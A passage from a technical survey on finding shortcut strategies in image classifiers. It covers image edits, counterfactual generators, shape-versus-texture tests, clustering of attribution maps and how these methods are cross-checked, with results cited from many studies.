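Classifier A adds up the evidence, so the tag raises its score by 3 points with or without a horse. Classifier B gives a high score only when the picture contains both a horse and the tag, while classifier C gives one when the picture contains either. Someone who only removed tags from horse photographs would see no change in C's score and wrongly conclude that the tag has no effect on it. Pasting the tag onto pictures without horses would reveal the mistake, because C's score would rise. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both kinds of edit when they tested the source tag.

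An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. Suppose a network's score for "racket" starts at −6, a person in the image adds 3, a racket adds 6, and the function $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns the total $s$ into a probability. There is no interaction in the scores, because a person adds 3 with or without a racket. But a person raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95 when there is a racket, and only from 0.002 to 0.05 when there isn't.

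Plumb and colleagues found a similar pattern in unedited photographs. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without people, a gap of 45.4 percentage points. In pictures without rackets, the presence of people changed its accuracy by only 0.5 points. The effect of people on accuracy therefore depended heavily on whether a racket was present, but this doesn't prove that the network looks for a person and a racket together. The network was right on 99.5% of the pictures with people but no racket, but there were so many of these pictures that they still accounted for about 40% of its errors.

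In unedited photographs, a racket without a player may also be smaller or lie at an unusual angle, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the player. Editing keeps the rest of the picture the same but leaves traces, in this case a grey box where the people were. The two comparisons agree, which makes it much more likely that the network uses people to detect rackets.

### Inserting an artifact into many images

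Adding an artifact to an image is often easier than removing one, because removal leaves a gap to fill. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) added artifacts to test a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They first used a variant of SpRAy that clusters each attribution map together with its image. One of the four clusters contained mostly pictures with black frames, which some instruments for photographing skin produce. Another contained many pictures with rulers.

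They then added a black frame, ruler marks or a red circle to 884 pictures. Red circles don't occur in the data, so the circle indicates roughly how much any foreign object disturbs the network. The table shows how much the network's score changed, in percentage points.

| Added artifact | Average, benign lesions | Average, malignant lesions | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
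| Ruler | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 |

The frame shifted the score towards "malignant" by about the same amount for both kinds of lesion, so there was almost no interaction between the frame and the kind of lesion. The number of benign lesions that the network classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228, an increase equal to 22% of the 884 pictures.

The ruler had no more effect on average than the red circle, so the network hardly uses the strategy suggested by the cluster with rulers, at least for most pictures. The red circle is a weaker control for the frame, because a frame covers far more of the picture. A frame in a colour that never occurs in the data would have been a better comparison.

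A pasted artifact may also too closely resemble one in the training data. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes collecting new examples of a suspected pattern from search engines and blending them into ImageNet pictures of other classes. If the network then switches its prediction to the class it is suspected of linking to the pattern, it must respond to the pattern more generally.

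Inserting an artifact can show that it changes the classifier's prediction, but not how many ordinary predictions depend on it. To find out how many depended on the frames, Mikołajczyk and colleagues would have had to remove the frames from pictures that already had them.

### Swapping a region with a counterfactual image

When an edit does have to fill a gap, the other class can supply the content. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, start with a counterfactual image, a version of the picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. They make it with a cycle-GAN, a system of networks that learns to translate pictures of one class into another and back. They then copy part of the real image $x_R$ into the counterfactual $x_C$:

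$$x_H = m \odot x_R + (1 - m) \odot x_C$$

This is the formula for a masked image, with the counterfactual as the fill. The difference $f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C)$ measures how much of the score for the original class $i$ the copied region restores. The program looks for a small region that restores much of the score by ranking the pixels with an attribution method that compares the two images, and trying masks of different sizes.

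Changing only the suspected feature can separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together. If most horses in a dataset have a tag, a cycle-GAN trained on that dataset will probably remove both the horse and the tag. Copying only the tag back would then show whether the tag is enough to restore the answer "horse".

Eckstein and colleagues applied the method to electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses. A network can classify these images by the neurotransmitter the synapse releases. Human experts can't, so nobody could have suggested which feature to edit. The masks highlighted details such as a slight change in brightness in the gap between the two cells.

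To compare attribution methods, they plotted the restored score against the size of the copied region and measured the area under the curve. On the synapses, the best method that used the counterfactual scored 0.79, the best ordinary method 0.61, and random maps 0.41. In another test, the class depended on which of three shapes was missing from the picture. Integrated Gradients scored 0.48, no better than random maps, but 0.91 with the counterfactual as its baseline. The comparison somewhat favours the methods that use the counterfactual, because the ordinary ones don't use the image into which the program copies the pixels.

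The method needs a separate cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, which would mean 499,500 for ImageNet. Eckstein and colleagues also discarded every counterfactual that the classifier gave a probability below 0.8 of belonging to the new class. The results therefore describe only the pictures that were easy to translate, and a strategy the classifier uses on the others could go unnoticed.

### Counterfactual images from a diffusion model

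A cycle-GAN learns only from the dataset, while other generators use the classifier to decide what to change. The simplest way is to search for the smallest change to the pixels that produces a different classification, but this tends to find meaningless adversarial patterns. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time, can prevent this. Some generators follow the classifier's gradient towards the new class and pass each change through these denoising steps, which filter out most of the adversarial patterns.

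In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) find and correct Clever Hans strategies using images altered to change the classifier's label. For example, a generator might alter a portrait labeled "smiling" until the classifier labels it "not smiling". The altered image is a true counterfactual if the person has stopped smiling, and a false one if the person is still smiling and only a watermark has changed, since the new label is then wrong.

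Someone or something has to sort the images into these two kinds. Bender and colleagues call this the teacher and tried three types:

- A person looks at the original and the altered image side by side. This takes knowledge of the subject but none of machine learning, and nobody has to name the confounder beforehand.
- A reference network, trained on data without the false correlation, labels the altered image. If it agrees with the classifier's new answer, the counterfactual is true.
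- A program compares the change with a map $M$ that is 1 where the relevant feature lies and −1 elsewhere. It adds up $|x - \tilde{x}| \cdot M$ over all pixels, where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image. If the pixels of the object changed by 10 in total and the background by 25, the sum is −15 and the counterfactual is false.

Bender and colleagues added the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels and retrained the classifier. As a control, they used a teacher that sorted the images at random. On the Squares dataset, the random teacher reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while all three real teachers improved it.

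After correction, the counterfactuals changed the square instead of the background in Squares, the facial expression instead of the watermark in portraits of smiling people, the hair colour instead of the make-up in portraits sorted by hair colour, and the cells that define an ovarian follicle's stage instead of the follicle's size. These were selected examples, but accuracy averaged over the four groups also rose on all five datasets, for instance from 65.9% to 83.9% for the follicles. Delzer and Bender also found this correction method the most consistently effective of those they compared, although both of them worked on both studies.

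Most of these results come from the reference network, which was trained on data that a user with a confounded dataset wouldn't have. The results also depend heavily on the generator. The table shows average accuracy over the four groups after correction with each of four generators.

| Dataset | Before correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
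| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE helped with the watermark but not with the background in Squares or the colour cast in Camelyon17. Bender and colleagues report that some generators favour changing only a few pixels, which would explain this difference. Someone using only ACE might have concluded that the Squares network had no Clever Hans strategy.

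A generator can also reproduce the correlation in its training data. If nearly all the blond people in the data are women, it may turn a dark-haired man into a blond woman, swapping one majority group for the other. Hair color and gender then change together, so nobody can tell which change altered the classifier's answer. Bender and colleagues mention this failure as a reason for choosing SCE.

Another weakness of some diffusion methods is that they need an extra classifier that works on noisy images to guide the edits. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) call these methods fragile for this reason in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. They build the guidance into the generator instead, as a layer of concepts that a person can understand.

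*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a classifier. It learns which features distinguish two sets of images, such as scans of patients and healthy people, and swaps only those features. He and Gori present its lower sensitivity to a classifier's biases as an advantage. That may be true for studying a disease, but someone looking for a classifier's decision strategies needs to see those biases.

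### Counterfactuals built from sufficient regions

It is also possible to keep the classifier and drop the generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that a generated image explains one opaque model with another, so a user can't tell whose preferences it reflects. Its method builds the edit from evidence that the classifier has already used:

1. Take an image that the classifier calls healthy and find the most similar image that it calls diseased.
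2. Look up the sufficient or complete region of the diseased image and list the pixel values that occur in it.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of where that region was.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list and run the classifier again.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the image differs too much from the original. In the second case, start again with a larger rectangle.

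The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, all classified as negative. With complete regions, the method changed the label of 85% of the scans and 67% of the skin pictures while staying within a set distance of the original. Within those distances, it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. With larger changes allowed, both succeeded more often on the skin pictures, but sometimes by replacing the whole lesion. The GAN's counterfactuals also resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one standard change that worked on nearly every image.

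The edits don't have to look like real disease. If a small patch that no doctor would recognise as a tumour changes the classifier's answer to "tumour", that reveals a problem. But the method transfers pixel values without their arrangement, so it tests brightness and colour at one place rather than shape or texture. It also lacks a model of realistic images, which makes it more prone to patches that change the answer merely because they are unfamiliar.

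### Shape against texture

These edits each change a particular object, mark or region, but researchers have also tested whole types of evidence, such as shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 images from 16 classes using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A network that classifies the example as a cat is relying on shape, and one that classifies it as an elephant is relying on texture.

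The shape share is $n_s/(n_s + n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. It reached 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training data. For years afterwards, many researchers took it as established that convolutional networks rely on texture.

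Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They object that the repainted textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, and that they cover the background as well as the object, so the images show more texture than shape. People also gave their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have led them to think of shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that supports the point about the background. When researchers made the background of the conflict images white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount restored.

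### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one type of evidence at a time. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from 16 classes. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

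| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

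They conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. In their tests, a ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but little more than a quarter when local shape was disrupted. The conflict images had suggested instead that a ResNet-50 uses texture.

However, the edits were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter with almost the same settings left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. This could explain some of the difference between the columns. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and models were tested on the same edits. They show that people cope with disrupted local shape far better than the basic ResNet-50 does.

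Results also differ between kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite pictures. On average, the networks for photographs were affected most by disrupted shape, those for medical images were the most dependent on colour, and those for aerial and satellite pictures were affected most by reduced texture. So there may be no general answer to which cue such networks rely on most.

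The two experiments also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Suppose an elephant's texture gives "elephant" 3 points, a cat's shape gives "cat" 2 points, and the class with the most points wins. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture is then classified as an elephant. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary picture of a cat, the shape still gives "cat" 2 points and no other class gets any, so the answer is still right. The conflict test measures which cue has more influence when the two disagree, while the removal test measures whether the network can still classify the image correctly without one of them.

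Even a single set of conflict images can give different results depending on which classes a network can choose from. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested convolutional networks on the images from Geirhos and colleagues. When the networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, they named the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, for a shape share of 16%. Restricting the choice to a preselected set of classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%, for a shape share of 40%.

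A ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises each cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Kim and colleagues therefore built a new set of 6,000 images with separate shape and texture cues, and measured the response to each cue on its own. People agreed much more on what the new images showed. Agreement about textures was 0.80, compared with 0.29 for the old images, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

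### Features that nobody thought to edit

A researcher has to suspect a feature before editing it, unless a generator happens to change it first. Plumb and colleagues reduced this problem by testing every pair of objects they could, about 2,700 in all. They used the COCO dataset, whose hand-drawn object outlines let a program hide any labelled object automatically. For each pair, they hid the second object in pictures that contained both. For 29 pairs, this changed the network's prediction about the first object at least 40% of the time.

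Some of these would have been hard to guess. The network had learned that a cat makes a tie less likely, so hiding the cat could make it detect the tie. It also used the presence of people to detect toothbrushes. Toothbrushes were no more common in pictures with people than in others, so looking for correlations in the data would have missed this pair. But the search covered only objects with a drawn outline, which excluded watermarks, blur and colour casts.

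## Comparing the methods and checking their findings against one another

The methods have different weaknesses, so one can sometimes find what another has missed. SpRAy doesn't need drawn outlines, so it can find watermarks that Plumb and colleagues' search would miss, but it may miss a watermark that occurs in only a few pictures.

| Method | What goes in | What it identifies | What the user must know beforehand | What it tends to miss | Rough computing cost |
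|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering attribution maps | One map for each image of a class | Groups of images with relevance in similar places | Nothing about the confounder | Rare strategies; features that change position | One forward and one backward pass per image |
| Clustering internal features | Relevances or activations from inside the network | Groups of images for which the network uses similar features | Nothing about the confounder | Rare strategies; strategies that depend on position | About the same, plus fitting the groups |
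| Comparison with reference models | Maps from the classifier and two other networks | Regions that matter both to the classifier and to a network that predicts a suspected attribute | The attribute, with labels | Every other attribute | Training two more networks |
| Optimised mask | One image, a loss and a fill | One region that keeps or changes the answer | Nothing about the confounder | Other regions that would also do | Hundreds of forward and backward passes per image |
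| Search for sufficient regions | One image, a threshold and a fill | Several regions that are each enough for the answer | Nothing about the confounder | Regions the search never reaches; patterns across images | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes per image |
| Changing the image | Many images and a planned edit | The effect of one feature on the answer | The feature, unless a generator proposes it | Features that nobody edits | One forward pass per edited image, plus the work of editing |

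The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. LRP needs only one backward pass per image (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*), so a class of 1,000 images takes 1,000 passes. Optimising a mask in 300 steps per image takes 300,000 passes for the same class. Attribution methods that hide random parts of the image can need even more computation. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used between 50 and 8,000 classifier runs per image, and their comparison of over 300 variants on 1,000 images took close to a billion runs.

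### Whether people notice a confounder they don't suspect

Someone can cluster attribution maps without already suspecting a confounder, but still has to recognise it in the clusters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how well explanations help with this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

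They then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, they counted the network as relying on the signal. For the normal networks used as a comparison, the share was below 10%. The study covered three kinds of explanation:

- attribution maps from four gradient-based methods
- concept activation, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "tag"
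- training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using a visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

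| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network and ideal map, tag in image | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, tag in image | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag-reliant and normal network, tag in image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag-reliant and normal network, no tag in image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

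The maps of the tag-reliant network highlighted the tag, but the maps of the normal network also highlighted it to a lesser degree, which could cause a false alarm. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks. No attribution method worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The last row represents a user who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user. On their scale, however, three of the four values indicate only weak similarity, so the maps of the two networks did differ. We would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ to interpret this. But the conclusion about users is probably right, because a user with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

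Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it produced no false positives, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only other concepts, such as medical ones, the results for the two kinds of network were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking also worked only if the user started from an image that contained the signal.

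In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With any of the three explanations, it was 3 among people who had not been warned about possible signals, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, the median fell to 2 only for those shown concept activation.

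### Information in the maps that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain information about an unknown signal, but in a form people can't perceive. They replaced the human user with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the program on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from the explanations which of the other 60 networks relied on the signal. The explainer divergence score is the program's accuracy on this test, where guessing would score 50%.

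The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
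| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the program got at least 98% of the attribution maps right even for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it was planted in. A person would see nothing unusual in these maps. On dSprites, the program got 59% to 69% of such maps right.

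Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with a planted stripe, maps of pure noise scored between 0.96 and 1 on all three main measures, about the same as ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to 0 between random images, so the score probably depends a good deal on how the maps are prepared.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether maps look different and whether people act on them. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a program can tell two kinds of network apart after training on 140 labelled examples that all involved the same signal. Someone with one classifier and no suspicion about what it relies on wouldn't have those examples. The program was also not tested on signals it hadn't trained on. It may have told the networks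 apart by some side effect of their training on altered images, which wouldn't show what they rely on.

SpRAy falls between the two, since a program compares the maps but has no labels to learn from. Neither study tested SpRAy. The warning about images without the signal applies less to it, because a user who clusters a whole class will normally include images with the confounder. It could still raise false alarms, although the clusters of coloured digits depended mostly on what each network had learned.

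### The same two clusters from four attribution methods

Repeating the clustering with several attribution methods can help guard against the quirks of any one of them. Pathak, Chaubey and Gupta (2026) did this in *ReMoDEx* for a VGG16 network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, viral pneumonia, lung opacity and normal, with a test accuracy of 86.27%. They computed maps with Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, then standardised, grouped and interpreted each set in the same way.

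The same two strategies recurred in all four sets. In one, the relevance was in the centre of the chest, and in the other it was at the borders and corners of the image. Pathak and colleagues treat the border cluster as a possible shortcut. When they hid central or peripheral regions, the network's confidence and predicted class changed.

A fault in one attribution method probably didn't produce the border cluster, since the four methods work differently. But they all shared the same network, images and grouping procedure. The division between centre and edge is also coarse, so the four sets of maps could all produce it while placing different images in each cluster. The border cluster might contain printed characters, like those that indicated COVID-19 in an earlier example, black margins or shoulders.

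Hiding the border is a useful check, but the unfamiliar fill could itself change the classifier's answer. A stricter test would be to hide the border in images from both clusters. If the clusters reflect two strategies, the classifier's confidence should fall more for images in the border cluster. Occlusion was also one of the four attribution methods, so for the occlusion maps, hiding the border partly repeats the original measurement.

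### Why rankings of attribution methods disagree

A user choosing a second attribution method might look for a ranking. Many rankings use pixel flipping, which hides parts of an image step by step in order of their scores, much as Formby and colleagues did to check their masks. If the attribution map is accurate, the class probability should fall quickly when the highest-scored parts are hidden first and slowly when the lowest-scored parts are hidden first.

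Blücher and colleagues ran 40 versions of this test, varying the fill, the number of patches and the network. They got 17 different rankings when they hid the highest-scored patches first and 23 when they hid the lowest-scored first. With patches from other training images as the fill, Integrated Gradients beat LRP and plain gradients in the highest-first test but came last in the lowest-first test. With fill from a diffusion model, these two results were reversed.

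Let $b$ be the average class probability as patches are removed in random order, $H$ the average when the highest-scored patches are removed first, and $L$ the average when the lowest-scored are removed first. The best possible map lowers $H$ from $b$ to 0 and raises $L$ from $b$ to 1. If the fill confuses the network so badly that $b$ is only 0.1, all reasonable maps have an $H$ between 0 and 0.1, and small chance effects can change their ranking. With a realistic fill, $b$ might be 0.7, which leaves plenty of room for maps to differ in $H$ but much less in $L$.

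Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over random order:

$$(L - b) + (b - H) = L - H$$

The baseline $b$ cancels out. With this score, the 40 versions gave only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

People can't easily judge which fill is harmless. Blücher and colleagues found that, unlike a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with modern training stayed confident even when blank patches covered much of the image, because it had learned to ignore them.

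*Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms, in theory and with examples, that these rankings are highly sensitive to the fill. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, the same two methods were always the best at finding regions whose removal lowered confidence, but their order depended on the fill. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises maps for this kind of test, uses two fills in its evaluation because of this sensitivity.

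The fill used for the hidden parts of an image can also change the explanation. *3D ReX* (2025) describes a network that detects strokes in brain scans. When the researchers filled the hidden parts with zeros, the explanation largely overlapped with the damaged tissue. Using patches from a healthy scan moved the explanation to a different part of the brain, and using the average brightness of the patients' scans produced nothing they could interpret.

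The formula that turns classifier runs into attribution scores may hardly matter. Pihlgren and Främling compared several such formulas on the same randomly masked images. With thousands of masks per image, four of them scored between 24.0% and 25.8% on Blücher and colleagues' measure. With 50 masks, they scored between 6.8% and 16.0%. How the image was divided into segments and how the masks were smoothed also made more difference than the formula. A second method that uses the same segments, masks and fill is therefore a weak check on the first.

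### Retraining the network before the test

Retraining on the altered images can also keep an unfamiliar fill from affecting the result. In a test called ROAR, researchers remove the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset and train the network again. If its accuracy drops sharply, the attribution map must have found the important pixels. Many popular attribution methods did no better in this test than choosing pixels at random.

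Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test is at fault because pixels with negative scores stay in the image and can reveal the object. In one picture, part of a kite had negative scores, so a retrained network could still learn to recognise the kite. They propose keeping the highest-scored pixels instead and retraining only the network's last layer, which is about 100 times faster than retraining the whole network on the same pixels.

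In their version, a score of 0 means that a map doesn't separate important pixels from unimportant ones. Integrated Gradients did well on a ResNet-50, scoring 21.5, but scored only 3.3 on a Swin transformer. They suggest two causes, one of which is that inputs can cancel each other out. Suppose the output is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and both inputs equal 1. On the straight path from the baseline (0, 0), the two inputs are always equal and cancel out, so Integrated Gradients gives both a score of 0, even though changing either input alone would change the output. Adding noise along the path avoids the exact cancellation, and a method that does this scored about 30 on both networks.

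One argument for the new test is that it ranks Integrated Gradients above plain gradients, as theory predicts. Blücher and colleagues found plain gradients slightly better on a ResNet-50, at 0.25 against 0.23. They used absolute values averaged over patches, which may partly explain why their ranking differs. Neither ranking measures how well a method finds confounders, so a user is better off choosing two methods that work differently than looking for a single best method.

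### A cross-check on 100 horse pictures

Combining different families of methods makes for a stronger check than changing the attribution formula. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Cluster the attribution maps of a class and decide which feature each cluster represents.
2. Compute a mask for every image, using the same loss, weights and fill, and note what each mask keeps. Whoever does this should follow a fixed rule and not know the clusters.
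3. Count the images on which the two methods agree and disagree.
4. Edit the images on which they disagree, along with a sample of the others.
5. Repeat the analysis with another attribution method and with a network trained from another random seed.

Suppose someone does this with 100 pictures that a classifier labels "horse", some of which have a source tag. The numbers are invented.

| | Mask keeps only the tag | Mask keeps something else | Total |
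|---|---|---|---|
| Map in the tag cluster | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Map in another cluster | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The methods agree on 18 + 74 = 92 images. This sounds better than it is, because most images have nothing to do with the tag under either method. If the two assignments were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 65.6% of images by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

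$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.656}{1 - 0.656} \approx 0.77$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With 100 images, its standard error is about 0.08, so another sample could plausibly give 0.65 or 0.9. It also helps to look at the tag alone. Of the 26 images that at least one method assigned to the tag, both methods assigned 18, or 69%.

### Images on which the methods disagree

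In the six images that only the masks assign to the tag, the tag and the horse are probably each enough to produce the classifier's answer. Attribution methods often divide the credit in such cases, as Integrated Gradients did in the capped sum described earlier, where each input got ½. A map with half its relevance on each feature lies halfway between a map of the tag alone and a map of the horse alone. If the horse gets slightly more than half, the map is closer to the horse maps, and clustering will probably group it with them.

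A mask with a strong area penalty keeps only the tag, because the tag is smaller. Both findings are then correct, because the classifier uses both features and the tag alone would be enough. A series of masks of different sizes should show both features. *MOXIE* (2026) describes a method that produces such a series for each image, in which each mask makes a different trade-off between the size of the region and the classifier's confidence.

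Editing the six pictures can test this explanation. The table is based on the assumption that removing both features changes the label. If the label stays the same, the background alone is enough to produce it.

| Label without the tag | Label without the horse | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | Either feature is enough |
| Changes | Horse | The tag decides, and clustering put the image in the wrong group |
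| Horse | Changes | The horse decides, and the mask worked only because of its fill |
| Changes | Changes | The classifier needs both |

These are the four images of the two-by-two test, which is applied here to one picture at a time. For the two images that only clustering assigns to the tag, removing the tag is the most useful edit. If the score barely changes, the relevance on the tag was probably a false alarm. If the score falls but the label stays the same, the tag contributes evidence but is not enough for the answer.

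The last step is to repeat the analysis with a second attribution method and on networks trained from other seeds. If a second method puts only 3 images of the same network in the tag cluster instead of 20, at least one of the methods must be giving a misleading picture of that network. But if the number falls to 3 in a network trained from another seed, both results may be right, because networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features. Repeating with other seeds shows how often a training procedure produces a strategy, but it can't show that the particular network someone intends to use is free of it.

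To test their shortcut groups, Achara and colleagues trained four networks for each setting and tried other attribution methods, including Grad-CAM for the ResNet and two methods designed for transformers. With every method, the riskiest groups contained more errors than a random selection. This shows that the groups are useful for finding errors, although different methods could still group different images together.

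### When two methods share a flaw

Two methods can agree closely because they make the same mistakes. Suppose a classifier relies on the tag in 50 of 100 pictures, and each method misses 10 of those 50 but never wrongly reports reliance on the tag in the other 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 2 of the same pictures, and they will agree on about 84 of the 100. If they always miss the same 10, they will agree on all 100. Kappa is then 1 and there are no disagreements to investigate, even though the number of pictures missed by both methods has risen from about 2 to 10.

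Two methods can even be the same calculation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares a class activation map, which uses the weights of the last layer, with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients. After rescaling, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25. The researchers add that such a map only spreads the evidence in the class score across the image, so it isn't an independent measurement of the decision.

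Clustering LRP maps and optimising masks have less in common, but both show where in an image the evidence is. If a classifier recognises horses by the texture of their coats, or by how large they are in the frame, both methods will highlight the horse and neither result will look wrong. Bender and colleagues mention sensitivity to geometric transformations as something attribution methods can miss. To find such a strategy, a researcher would have to rotate or resize the horse, or change its coat, in pictures where the methods' results agree.

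A researcher can plant a strategy in a classifier to measure how much two methods both miss. The researcher could add a mark to some of the training pictures, train a copy of the classifier on them, confirm that it relies on the mark, and run the whole procedure on it. The number of marked pictures that both methods miss directly measures their shared errors, at least for confounders that resemble the mark.
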